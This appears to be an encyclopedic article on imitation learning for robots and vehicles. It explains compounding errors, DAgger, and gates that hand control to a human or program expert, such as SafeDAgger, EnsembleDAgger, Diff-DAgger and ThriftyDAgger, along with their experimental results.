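# Safe imitation learning with expert takeover

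## Why an imitating learner needs an expert who can take over

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a program to do a task from an expert's examples. The expert is usually a person but sometimes another program. While the expert performs the task, a computer records each situation, or state, and the action the expert chose there. A learning algorithm then fits a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state, to those records. These methods are appealing because people can often demonstrate a task that they could not program, as Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues explain in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018).

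Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, is ordinary supervised learning with states as the inputs and the expert's actions as the correct outputs. An early success was ALVINN, a driving project at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s. A small neural network with 30 by 32 input units for the camera image, a single hidden layer of five units, and 30 outputs to choose among learned to steer a vehicle on a highway.

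### How small errors compound

In supervised learning, a model that does well on its training examples should do about as well on new ones, provided that they come from the same source. This condition fails when a policy controls a vehicle, because each action affects the next state. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, met this problem when they taught a small quadrotor drone to dodge trees. Their human pilot steered around trees early, so most of the recorded frames showed straight flight with trees off to the side. The learned controller was slightly worse than the pilot and sometimes brought the drone head-on to a tree, closer than the pilot had ever been, where it needed a hard turn that the data did not include.

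*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the expected number of mistakes an imitating learner makes. Suppose that the learner, the policy under training, departs from the expert's action with probability *e* per step, measured on the states that the expert visits. Until its first mistake, the learner visits only states that the expert visits, so the chance of a mistake somewhere in a run of *T* steps is at most *Te*. After that mistake, it may reach states for which it has no data. In the worst case, it is wrong at every remaining step, of which there can be nearly *T*. Multiplying *Te* by *T* gives a bound of *T*²*e* expected mistakes.

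With *e* = 0.0001 and *T* = 100, the learner would make an average of 0.01 mistakes per run if mistakes stayed isolated, or one in every hundred runs. The bound is an average of 1 per run, but at least 99 runs in 100 contain no mistake, and the remaining one may be wrong from the first mistake to the end. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction example whose formula, at these values, gives about 0.5 expected mistakes, or about half the bound and fifty times the figure for isolated mistakes.

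More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. In the same paper, a learner trained to copy a human player's steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart kept falling off the track however many laps it trained on, because the laps all looked alike and none showed a recovery. In Super Mario Bros., the learner got stuck against obstacles. The expert program it copied always jumped from a good distance, so the learner had never seen what to do right next to an obstacle.

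### DAgger: labels for the states the learner reaches

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects the expert's advice in the states where the learner actually ends up:

1. The expert performs the task, and the algorithm trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The learner runs the task itself and visits whatever states its own actions lead to.
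3. For each of those states the expert supplies the action he or she would have taken. This is a label, and nobody carries it out.
4. The algorithm pools the new labels with all the earlier data.
5. It trains a new policy on the pool and goes back to step 2. After the last round it returns the policy that did best in validation.

In an optional variant, a weighted coin flip determines whether the expert's action or the learner's is executed at each step of a run, and the probability of using the expert's action decreases from round to round.

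This reduces the extra cost from *T*²*e* to about *uTe* if three conditions hold. First, the training method must be a "no-regret" learner, meaning that over many rounds its average loss approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Second, some policy that the learner can represent must achieve a low loss *e* on the states visited during training. Third, the expert must be able to recover from the learner's mistakes. The quantity *u* measures this as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from the next step onwards. If *u* is 1, the running example returns to 0.01, plus a remainder that shrinks over the rounds.

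The *e* in DAgger's bound refers to states the learners visited, which are often harder than the expert's, so it need not be as small as the *e* of a clone. And *u* can be as large as *T*, in which case the bound is no better than cloning's. The guarantee is therefore weakest where mistakes are worst, such as at the edge of a cliff, where even a competent driver can't correct a wrong turn as they could on an open road.

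It worked well in the games. With one lap of training per round, about 1,000 data points, the kart stopped falling off the track altogether after 15 rounds. Mario learned to get unstuck by training on situations where he had been stuck.

### Is interaction really necessary?

Later theory has complicated the case for involving the expert during training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more the less probability it gives to the expert's action. They assumed that the learner can represent the expert's policy (realizability). With a deterministic expert and *n* demonstrations, the learner's reward then falls short of the expert's by at most a constant times *R* log|Π|/*n*, where *R* is the range of the total reward and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. If the same policy is used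 at every step and each step carries a reward, this bound grows only linearly with the number of steps *T*. No interactive method can do better without further assumptions about the policies.

Foster and colleagues avoid the extra factor of *T* by directly bounding the chance that learner and expert ever disagree during a run. This chance is the same whichever of them is in control, because the two runs coincide up to the first disagreement. Ross and Bagnell's arithmetic still holds when only the learner's error rate per step is known.

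The result depends on what one counts. Foster and colleagues counted whole demonstrations, while Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, counted labelled states. Their variant of DAgger asks for one label per round. It provably needs fewer labels than cloning as long as the expert can recover from mistakes with little loss and the ratio of the cost of an interactive label to that of a recorded one stays well below *R*/*u*. On several simulated control tasks of 1,000 steps, it matched or beat cloning with half the labels.

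Whether errors compound also depends on the kind of action. Foster and colleagues' theory requires the learner to match the expert exactly with high probability, which is feasible for a choice among buttons or words but not for a steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that with continuous actions the error can grow exponentially in *T*, even when the physical system damps disturbances by itself. The proof constructs two systems that the learner cannot tell apart from the demonstrations, where imitating the expert well in one destabilises the other. The theorem covers smooth, deterministic policies trained on demonstrations alone. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid the exponential growth, as can diffusion policies, which generate actions from random noise. Demonstrations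 that are spread widely enough can also prevent it. If the system itself may be unstable, no method restricted to ordinary demonstrations can avoid it in the worst case. Most of the robots and vehicles for which researchers build takeover designs have continuous actions, so compounding error remains a concern for them, and it may be worse than the quadratic bound suggests.

### When the learner's mistakes are real

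All of this concerns how well the learner performs after training. DAgger has another problem, which bounds on the final policy don't cover. To collect labels for bad states, the learner has to reach them by actually executing its bad actions. This is harmless in a game, but on a road or in a forest it can wreck the vehicle.

In the drone project, the pilot worked a joystick while the learner flew, and the commands went into the training data but had no effect on the drone. Without feedback, the pilot tended to turn too hard, so Ross and colleagues drew a line on the video to show roughly where the command would have taken the drone. Because the pilot also reacted late to surprising manoeuvres, they let the pilot label a recording played back at a third of the speed. They had no similar fix for the situations just before a crash, so they allowed the pilot to take control or force a landing.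 As a result, the learner collected examples only from the region where the pilot let it fly. They point out that DAgger's guarantee still holds if the learner can find a policy that stays inside that region.

Tossing a coin to decide whether the expert or the learner acts does not solve the problem. As Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer observe in *EnsembleDAgger* (2018), the toss ignores what the learner is about to do, so a highly unsafe action is as likely to be executed as a harmless one. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) ran DAgger for comparison in a driving task, with the expert's share of actions starting at 85% and shrinking by a factor of 0.85 after each round. By the fifth round, the learner was choosing more than half of the executed actions. They also argue that random switching makes the expert's labels worse, because a driver whose steering only sometimes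 takes effect perceives a lag and starts to overcorrect. Switching between two controllers that are each stable can also make the vehicle unstable.

### The takeover loop

If the expert's action matters most where the learner is about to fail, it makes sense to let the expert act there. A gate, the rule that decides at each step who is in control, replaces the coin. The learner acts until the gate predicts that the learner is entering a failure region, where it would probably depart from the expert's behaviour or fail the task. The gate then hands control to the expert, and the system executes the expert's actions and records them with the states in which the expert chose them. Once the situation is safe again, the learner resumes control. Between runs, the algorithm retrains the learner on the enlarged dataset. If that works, the failure region shrinks and takeovers become rarer.

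So one intervention both prevents the harm and provides an example of recovery from the kind of state missing from the demonstrations. But if the expert steps in early, the data only show how to leave the edge of a failure region, not how to recover from deeper inside it.

A takeover and a label may contain the same action, but the expert's action is carried out only in a takeover. The expert then sees the effect of each command and can adjust the next one, which is why Kelly and colleagues expect better data from uninterrupted stretches of control. Their method records the expert only during takeovers. *EnsembleDAgger* requires the expert's action at every step, even when the learner is driving, so it also collects labels. Providing them is easy for a program but a lot of work for a person.

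### Who works the gate

In a human-gated design, the expert watches and decides when to step in. In Kelly and colleagues' system, the driver took over by turning the steering wheel and gave control back by pressing a button. No software has to predict failure because the expert judges when it is likely. But the expert has to pay attention the whole time, and Kelly and colleagues warn that their method is unsuitable where a person cannot quickly recognise danger and react to it. The design also requires one expert per robot. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) addresses this with an automatic trigger that calls for help when the contact forces a robot measures differ from those it predicted, so one person can look after several robots.

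In a robot-gated design, the learner's own software determines when to request help from the expert. The signal may be a predicted disagreement with the expert, uncertainty about the right action, or an estimate that the task is going wrong. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) is a recent example that uses a robot arm and a remote human operator. The expert can do something else between requests, but if the gate misses a failure, nobody may be watching. While human gating depends on the person's vigilance, robot gating depends on the quality of a prediction, which often comes from the same limited data as the learner.

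The timing of the handover also matters, although *TimelyDAgger* (2026) notes that earlier work on robot gating focused on whether to call the expert and rarely treated timing as a separate question. Some designs have no gate. *BlenDAgger* (2026), for example, mixes the human's corrections with the learner's actions and never passes full control from one to the other.

### Safe during training, or safe afterwards

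"Safe" can describe either the combined system of learner, gate and expert during training, or the learner acting alone afterward. If the gate gave every step to the expert, the combined system would be as safe as the expert, but training would yield only ordinary demonstrations, and the learner would be a plain clone whose errors compound. A gate that never called the expert would let the learner see its own mistakes but do nothing to prevent them. Menda and colleagues aim for a compromise in which the learner takes as large a share of the actions as possible while the probability of failure stays below a limit.

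Evidence that a trained policy is safe does not show that training it was safe, and vice versa. The main measures in Kelly and colleagues' experiments, collisions and road departures with the learner in control, describe the trained policy. In the tests with a real car, the obstacles were simulated and a safety driver was in the car throughout, so the tests did not measure the risk of training among real obstacles. The distinction becomes less important only if the gate stays in place after training. Kelly and colleagues suggest something like this for future work, using the learner's doubt to decide when a more cautious controller should take over.

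### Whether the world can start again

A mistake during training matters more when the learner can't try again. When the kart fell off its track, the game put it back in the middle. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, compare a driving program that gets a new car after every crash with one that has "only one car to burn". They point out that earlier formal work on imitation all assumes the first case, in which training consists of many separate runs of *T* steps. DAgger's guarantee also relies on this assumption.

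Physical robots lie in between. A failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot in a position from which it cannot continue, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues describe in *Physical AI* (2026), and a person then has to spend time on the reset. Other tasks allow no reset. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a program imitates a software company's sales representative by email. Nobody can reset a relationship with a client, and no simulation would anticipate everything clients might need.

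Without resets, the bounds stop being useful, because *T* becomes the system's whole lifetime. A run of *T* steps cannot contain more than *T* mistakes, so *T*²*e* is uninformative once *T* reaches 1/*e*. In the running example, that happens at 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes for a drone that receives ten commands a second. Linear growth only delays the problem, since *Te* reaches 1 at 10,000 steps and even one mistake may be unacceptable. A learner that cannot be reset needs an error rate that keeps falling, and an expert available until that rate is low enough. Cohen and colleagues designed their imitator for this case. It learns in a single unbroken run and defers to the expert less and less often.

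## Predicting disagreement with the expert

The most direct signal for a robot-gated design is disagreement between the learner and the expert, since it hardly matters which is in control when both would do the same thing. But the expert's action is unknown until the expert takes it, and a gate that requests it at every step saves the expert no work. Designers have therefore tried to predict disagreement from past examples, or to use the learner's uncertainty instead.

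### A second model that predicts discrepancy

In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) presented SafeDAgger, a method that trains a second model to predict when the learner will disagree with the expert. Their learner was a neural network that steered and braked a car in TORCS, a racing simulator, using only the image from a front camera. The expert was a hand-written program that read the car's position, heading and speed, and its distance to other cars, directly from the simulator. The second model, which they call a safety policy, estimates from the camera image whether the learner's steering is close to the expert's.

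The safety policy's training labels come from comparing the learner's steering angle with the expert's on recorded images. Angles range from −1 to 1. An image is labeled 0, for unsafe, if the squared difference between the two angles exceeds a threshold τ, and 1 otherwise. Zhang and Cho set τ to 0.0025, which allows a difference of up to 0.05, and about 22% of the initial training images then counted as unsafe. Braking did not affect the labels. After training, the safety policy no longer needs the expert's action.

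A learner usually makes smaller errors on images it has trained on than on new ones, so labels from its training set alone would understate how often it disagrees with the expert. Zhang and Cho therefore recorded extra expert driving for the safety policy and pooled it with the learner's data. They also argued that the safety policy's task is easier than the learner's, since telling a crowded road from an empty one is simpler than calculating a steering angle. The images it rated as unsafe tended to show other cars or the start of a sharp bend, which fits this argument. However, the safety policy is only a couple of layers on top of the learner's image features, so neither the safety policy nor the learner can use information that those features leave out.

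In each round, the learner drove where the safety policy predicted agreement, and the expert drove elsewhere. Zhang and Cho added only the images rated unsafe, with the expert's actions, to the training pool, then retrained both models. Three rounds added 70,000 images. For comparison, they ran ordinary DAgger, which collected up to 390,000 images per round, and trained on random samples of the same sizes.

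They tested the learner on three new tracks, for up to three laps each, both with and without traffic. Right after the initial cloning, it drove without a fault while the gate was active, and the expert was in control 7.11% of the time on empty tracks and 10.81% in traffic. The expert's share of the driving shrank from round to round, and after the third round the learner no longer needed the gate. It had also improved much faster than under DAgger. The trend was similar in an additional run where the safety policy predicted the discrepancy one second ahead, which would give a human driver some warning. Still, 18 laps at most are too few to learn much about rare crashes, and the expert was a program that could take over instantly.

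### The rule that sees the expert's action

Later papers often compare their gates with an idealised version called SafeDAgger\*. It obtains the expert's action at every step, calculates the true discrepancy instead of using a safety policy, and lets the learner act if the discrepancy is below τ. Since SafeDAgger\* makes no prediction errors, its failures show problems with discrepancy as a criterion. They don't show how often a trained safety policy would be wrong, so a comparison with SafeDAgger\* doesn't test SafeDAgger as Zhang and Cho built it.

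One such problem is that τ is the same everywhere. A car in the middle of a wide, empty road can steer quite differently from the expert without harm, while the same difference beside a wall may cause a crash. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017) point out in *DropoutDAgger* that any single threshold is too strict far from danger or too lax close to it. A better rule would lower the threshold near danger, but a learner without a model of its surroundings can't tell where the danger is. They use the learner's uncertainty instead, assuming that unfamiliar states tend to be the dangerous ones.

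### Measuring doubt with dropout

Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units on each pass. If it stays on after training, the network gives a slightly different output each time. DropoutDAgger runs the learner several times on the same observation. If at least a fraction *p* of the resulting actions lie within a distance τ of the expert's action, the system executes the learner's average action. Otherwise, it executes the expert's. The learner's actions should cluster around the expert's in familiar states and scatter in unfamiliar ones, where most will be farther than τ from the expert's action even if their average is within τ.

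Without dropout, all the outputs are identical and the rule becomes SafeDAgger\*. If *p* is zero, the learner always acts and the expert only supplies labels. If τ is zero, the expert always acts and the method reduces to behavioural cloning.

Menda and colleagues tested DropoutDAgger on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that earns reward for distance covered. They counted the combined system as safe if it earned about as much as the expert alone. DropoutDAgger met this standard, but SafeDAgger\* and ordinary DAgger did not. The learner improved about equally fast under all three. Adding noise to the learner's observations slowed learning for every method but did not make DropoutDAgger's combined system less safe. In a second task, a simulated car had to find its way out of a room using 100 noisy distance readings, while the expert knew the car's exact position. DropoutDAgger and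 SafeDAgger\* were both safe in this task, but SafeDAgger\*'s learner did worse.

DropoutDAgger still compares every output with the expert's action, so it needs that action at every step. It also has three settings (τ, *p* and the dropout rate), and for HalfCheetah the thresholds came from a search over many combinations. Running such a search on a real robot would risk the failures that the gate is meant to prevent.

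### Two conditions in EnsembleDAgger

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda et al., 2018) separated doubt from discrepancy. It replaced dropout with an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Training moves all the networks' outputs towards the expert's actions where there are data. Elsewhere the outputs are unconstrained and diverge, so the method uses their variance to measure doubt. In a small test with eight data points, the ensemble's uncertainty resembled that of a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model of uncertainty about a function, more than dropout's did. The ensemble also needed 300 passes through the data, compared with 2,400 for dropout.

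Let ā be the average of the networks' actions, *a*\* the expert's action and σ² the variance. The learner acts only if both conditions hold:

- the squared discrepancy ‖ā − *a*\*‖² is at most τ;
- the variance σ² is at most χ.

Suppose that five networks control a car's steering, with τ = 0.0025 and χ = 0.001. The expert would steer to 0.10, and the networks propose −0.20, 0.00, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40. Their average is 0.11, so the squared discrepancy is 0.01², or 0.0001, well below τ, and SafeDAgger\* would let the learner drive. But the proposals range from a left turn to a hard right. Their variance, the mean squared distance from the average, is 0.0424, more than forty times χ, so EnsembleDAgger hands control to the expert.

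If the networks had instead proposed 0.19, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.21, the variance would be 0.00004 and the doubt condition would hold. But their average would be 0.20, which gives a squared discrepancy of 0.01. This is four times τ, so the expert would again take over. The discrepancy condition is meant for this case, where the networks agree but are all wrong.

The doubt condition has the practical advantage that the software can check it without the expert. Many later papers use it alone, and their "Ensemble-DAgger" baseline is often a gate that uses only variance.

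### Agreement by chance

Menda and colleagues used a simulated inverted pendulum to find the states in which each condition lets the learner act. A pendulum's state is just its angle and speed, so they could plot all the states in two dimensions. The expert was a formula for the torque, and the learner was an ensemble of ten networks. Because the torque is limited, even the expert can't bring the pendulum back from some states.

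Before each round, they adjusted τ and χ so that each rule alone would let the learner act in the same fraction of all states, and this fraction grew from round to round. The doubt rule let the learner act around the states for which it had data, while the discrepancy rule let it act in states scattered over the map, including dangerous regions that it had never visited.

Away from the data, the learner's torque is too high in some states and too low in others, so it must cross the correct value in between. Near each crossing the discrepancy is small, even though the learner has no information about that region. An exact match would do no harm, but the rule also allows small errors, and near the point of no return a small error may be too large to recover from.

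In a second experiment, Menda and colleagues fixed the thresholds in advance, ran six rounds and repeated the procedure 30 times. A run failed if it reached a state from which the expert could not recover. With χ at 0.001, the doubt rule had no failures in 180 runs. Even if the runs were independent, that result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.7%. The discrepancy rule had some failures with τ at 0.1 and fewer with τ at 0.05, but the stricter setting also slowed learning. Both discrepancy thresholds are generous, allowing torque differences of 0.32 and 0.22 respectively when the maximum torque is 1.

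The learner also improved faster under the doubt rule, even though that rule let it act in far fewer states. Under the discrepancy rule, the expert kept correcting the learner in familiar, harmless states, so the system rarely left the expert's usual path and the new data added little to ordinary demonstrations. The doubt rule let the learner bring the pendulum to the edge of the states it had learned to handle, where the expert took over.

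The results on HalfCheetah were similar. The learner was an ensemble of five small networks, trained for seven rounds with one new run of up to 100 steps in each. Menda and colleagues tried five values of χ and five of τ, separately and in pairs, and repeated each setting 100 times. For any given loss in the combined system's score, the doubt rule produced a better learner than the discrepancy rule. Using both rules together always gave the combined system a higher score than using either alone, but produced a better learner than the doubt rule at only one setting, and only slightly. The scores measure distance run and the task has no defined failure, so these results support the pendulum findings on learning more than those on safety.

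### When several actions are right

All this assumes that each state has one right action, or nearly so, as Menda and colleagues state explicitly. People often violate this assumption. For example, a driver can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and a set of demonstrations may include both. High variance can then mean either that the learner lacks data or that it has plenty of data showing several good actions.

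The failure depends on the kind of network. A network that minimises squared error learns the average of the recorded actions, which may be to drive straight at the obstacle. All the networks in the ensemble learn the same average, so their variance is low and the gate does not call the expert. More flexible networks can represent both routes, and each produces one or the other. Their variance is then high even though every network produces a good plan, so the gate calls the expert unnecessarily.

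Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, demonstrated the second problem with a point that could travel clockwise or anticlockwise around a circle. The variance across the ensemble was high where the paths fork, even though the training data covered this place well. Designers often set the threshold from the variance on the training data, and Lee, Kang and Kuo suspect that many forks in those data raise it so high that unfamiliar states no longer exceed it.

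### Diff-DAgger: testing the action against the training data

Lee and colleagues' solution uses a diffusion policy. During training, the algorithm adds random noise to the expert's recorded action, and a network learns to predict that noise. To produce an action, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, ending with an action that follows one of the routes in the demonstrations.

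The gate needs only one network and reuses this training exercise on the learner's own action. It adds fresh noise to the action the learner has just generated, has the network predict that noise, and averages the squared error over 512 random draws. The error is small if the observation and action together resemble the training data. This holds whether the learner chose the left or the right route, because both are in the data. In most tasks, the expert takes over when the error exceeds the 99th percentile of errors on the training data, usually at two consecutive checks.

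To test the gate, Lee and colleagues trained simulated robot arms until the arms succeeded about half the time. The researchers then ran 100 attempts per task without help and recorded whether each gate would have called the expert.

| Task | Failed runs in which the gate called, Diff-DAgger / ensemble | Successful runs left alone, Diff-DAgger / ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 88% / 81% | 77% / 31% |
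| Pushing, one expert | 83% / 100% | 92% / 11% |
| Pushing, two experts | 100% / 29% | 52% / 90% |
| Plugging in a charger | 68% / 22% | 82% / 27% |

The two pushing experts turned the object in opposite directions, which created the kind of fork that should make an ensemble's members disagree. The ensemble gate called the expert in almost every run with one pushing expert but missed 71% of the failures with two, as one would expect if the forks had raised its threshold. However, the percentile and the number of consecutive checks also changed between the two tasks, so the comparison isn't clean. Lee and colleagues tried each gate at only one threshold per task, and a different choice might have narrowed some of the gaps. It would hardly have helped the ensemble on the charger task, where the gate called the expert more often in successful runs than in failed ones.

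A better gate also led to better training. With the same number of expert demonstrations, the camera-based learner on the charger task succeeded 84% of the time with Diff-DAgger, compared with 37% for the ensemble method and 49% for plain cloning. On a real robot that loaded bread into a toaster, Diff-DAgger succeeded in 95% of 20 attempts and cloning in 80% of 20. In the pushing task, a round of training with Diff-DAgger took 0.54 hours, about an eighth of the ensemble's time.

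### Asking at the fork

*Uncertainty Comes for Free* (He, Cao and Ciocarlie, 2025) also uses a diffusion policy but draws the opposite conclusion about forks, that the robot should ask for help there. One of its tasks shows why. A robot learned to open drawers from demonstrations divided equally among three drawers, with nothing to indicate which one the person wanted. Without help, it opened the bottom drawer in 85% of runs and the middle one in the rest. Every action was consistent with the demonstrations, but the robot often opened the wrong drawer.

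Their gate samples positions close to the robot's hand and records the direction in which the diffusion network would move each one. It then groups these directions with a mixture model. The uncertainty score is the sum of two terms. The first is the average of 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the groups' mean directions, which is 0 if they point the same way and 2 if they are opposite. The second is the spread within the groups, multiplied by a small constant. When the score exceeds the 95th percentile of its values on held-out data, a person takes control for a few steps. The method requires a policy that outputs target positions for the hand, because otherwise the network's outputs could not be read as directions in space.

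Plain variance did not work for this purpose. In a cup-stacking task it peaked while the robot was approaching the first cup, which it could do alone, and was low during the insertion that usually failed. The new measure put the doubt at the insertion. He and colleagues counted the steps of human help each method needed to succeed every time:

| Task | *Uncertainty Comes for Free* | Diff-DAgger | Whole task by hand |
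|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting unfamiliar objects | 16.9 | 30.2 | 76.6 |
| Stacking cups | 5.4 | 32.0 | 147.8 |
| Opening the intended drawer | 8.0 | 16.0 | 114.8 |

On four real-robot tasks, people had to control about 8% of the steps. In a lifting task, training on 80 steps of human control raised the robot's unaided success rate from 16% to 63%, while training on 132 steps of complete demonstrations raised it to only 31%.

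Whether a gate should call the expert at a fork depends on the task. A call wastes the expert's time if either way around an obstacle will do, but it is needed if the person wants one particular drawer, because the learner may otherwise open the wrong one. In both cases, the demonstrations show different actions after similar observations, so no measure calculated from the demonstrations alone can distinguish them, and somebody has to tell the designer whether the choice matters. The person's choice of drawer is an example of hidden context, which is information that affects the expert's actions but is missing from the learner's observations.

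### Doubt in large pretrained policies

The robots in these experiments learned one task at a time. Many current robots start from large policies pretrained on many tasks. These policies often generate actions by flow matching, a method related to diffusion. In flow matching, the network starts from random noise and moves it along a learned velocity field until it becomes an action.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, returned to ensembles but compared these velocities instead of the finished actions. Two networks that have both learned to pass on either side may produce different actions because they started from different noise. But their velocities should match when both are given the same half-finished action. They proved that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability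 distributions are, equals the integral from *s* = 0 (pure noise) to *s* = 1 (the finished action) of *s*/(1 − *s*) times the expected squared difference in velocity. Averaged over pairs of networks, this divergence approximates an upper limit on the part of the uncertainty that more data could remove.

One experiment tested whether uncertainty at the start of a task predicted failure, using the rank correlation between high uncertainty and low success, where 1 would be a perfect match. With only two networks, velocity disagreement had correlations of 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44 on three pretrained policies. The distance between finished actions, which is closer to what the older ensemble gates measure, had correlations of 0.50, 0.33 and −0.12. Velocity disagreement does not help with the drawer problem, because two networks trained on the same ambiguous data will both learn the ambiguity and so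 produce little disagreement.

Training even a second copy of a large policy takes a lot of compute. In *Coherent Moment Propagation*, Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate uncertainty from a single copy by treating the weights in its last layer as uncertain and calculating how this affects the action. They found an error in an earlier method, BayesDiff, which in effect draws new weights at each of the *T* steps that generate an action, so the resulting deviations largely cancel. Each step contributes a variance proportional to 1/*T*², so the total is proportional to 1/*T*, and the estimated uncertainty shrinks as the steps become finer. When the weights stay the same throughout, the deviations add up. On three simulated tasks, BayesDiff recovered between 6% and 23% of the variance it should have found, and the corrected method came within 0.2%.

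Pairs of separately trained networks still detected failures better on those tasks, though. The single-policy methods are also slow. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues found that every one they timed needed at least half a second per decision, and the more accurate version of their own method took 1.85 seconds on one large policy. Römer and colleagues' pair of networks added 89 milliseconds.

Dropout is still used, though not always to decide when the expert should take over. *VR-DAgger* (2026) applies it after a run has failed, to find the three moments of highest uncertainty, so that a person can correct short clips instead of watching the whole run. This saves time but does not prevent the failure.

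Newer gates have outperformed Diff-DAgger in tests run by their own designers. In all 13 settings that included both, *TimelyDAgger*'s monitor of the policy's internal features detected failures better than Diff-DAgger's denoising error. *Reward-DAgger* found that, on real robots, Diff-DAgger often called the expert during runs that were going well. Part of the problem is that capable policies can handle some unfamiliar situations. In tests by Römer and colleagues, two detectors that respond to unfamiliar observations correctly raised no alarm in 58% and 54% of successful runs, compared with 81% for velocity disagreement.

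## Predicting that the task will fail

The same discrepancy can be harmless while a robot arm crosses empty space but ruin a grasp a moment later. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats discrepancy as a poor measure of danger, even when a gate predicts it accurately. Doubt reflects how unfamiliar a situation is, not how precise the action has to be, so it can be low even when the robot is likely to fail. For example, a robot may have plenty of data on bringing a fork to someone's mouth or placing an object on a crowded shelf, and still be likely to fail because these tasks require precision.

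Disagreement among networks also fails to reveal mistakes that they all share. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) trained five copies of a policy that picks up a piece of candy and tested whether disagreement among them identified unsafe states. Disagreement scored 0.525, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Some gates therefore try to predict whether the learner will complete the task if it stays in control. This is difficult because a program usually learns to recognise failures from examples of them, and expert takeover is meant to prevent those failures.

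### ThriftyDAgger: estimating the chance of success

ThriftyDAgger calls the expert when either doubt or risk is high. It measures doubt by the variance across five networks, much as EnsembleDAgger does. It measures risk as 1 − *Q*, where *Q* is the output of another network, called a Q-function, that takes the current state and the learner's next action as input. *Q* approximates the probability that the learner will reach the goal from there, with a slight discount for every step this takes.

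To train this network, the designer needs a program that recognises success, such as a check that a ring is over its peg. The training target is 1 for a recorded state that meets the goal. For any other state, it is 0.9999 times the network's estimate for the next state and the action the learner would choose there. Over many updates, high values spread backwards from the goal to the states that lead to it. A run that never reaches the goal has no state with a target of 1, so its states should end up with a low *Q*.

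Hoque and colleagues set the thresholds for both risk and doubt from a single budget, the share of steps at which the expert is willing to receive a call. With a budget of 1%, the algorithm sets the risk threshold at the 99th percentile of the risk estimates for all the states the learner has visited. It sets the doubt threshold the same way and updates both after every run. The designer doesn't have to search for suitable thresholds, but total calls can exceed the budget because each signal gets the full 1%. In a simulated task, doubt triggered calls at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, nearly 2% together. The budget also limits only the number of calls, not how long the expert stays in control. And because the threshold is a percentile, the riskiest 1% of visited states count as dangerous even if the learner hardly ever fails, and no more than that count if it usually does.

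### How well it worked

In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. Every interactive method started from 30 demonstrations and trained for 10,000 steps. One of the comparison methods, LazyDAgger, is a version of SafeDAgger that encourages longer takeovers.

| Method | Learner alone after training | Learner with expert on call | Combined system during training | Expert-controlled training steps |
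|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24/100 | 17/20 | 48/73 | 1,540 |
| LazyDAgger | 48/100 | 11/20 | 37/67 | 996 |
| Human-gated | 57/100 | 20/20 | 83/83 | 1,705 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 49/100 | 12/20 | 62/80 | 2,555 |
| ThriftyDAgger, doubt only | 49/100 | 18/20 | 72/81 | 936 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73/100 | 20/20 | 76/86 | 4,153 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best learner, and both signals seem to have contributed. But its expert controlled more than twice as many steps as the human-gated expert, which gave the learner much more new data. Some of its advantage may come from the amount of that data rather than from when the expert took over. Plain cloning, with 45 demonstrations instead of 30, succeeded in 24 of 100 runs.

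Training was less safe with ThriftyDAgger than with a person watching. The combined system failed to finish the task in 10 of 86 training runs, while the human-gated system never failed. In a block-stacking task, ThriftyDAgger failed 9 times in 120 and the human-gated system failed once in 125. After training on that task, the human-gated learner was also slightly better, with 56 successes in 100 against 52 for ThriftyDAgger.

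Hoque and colleagues also trained a da Vinci surgical robot to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, using only camera images. Cloning failed in all 15 test runs. ThriftyDAgger's learner succeeded in 12 and the human-gated learner in 10, which is too small a difference to rank them. When an expert could take over, both succeeded every time.

The case for robot gating is stronger when one person supervises several robots. In a user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots doing the peg task. Under robot gating, they played a card-matching game until a chime called them to a robot. Under human gating, they had to watch all three robots instead of playing.

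| Method | Insertions completed | Takeovers | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 33.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 20.9 |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 17.7 |
| Human-gated | 5.1 | 10.6 | – |

Participants reported more frustration and mental effort with SafeDAgger and human gating than with the other two methods. SafeDAgger kept interrupting their card game, often for similar-looking situations, while human gating made them watch three robots at once. The study was small, but ThriftyDAgger had a large lead in both the robots' task and the card game.

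### Where the failures come from

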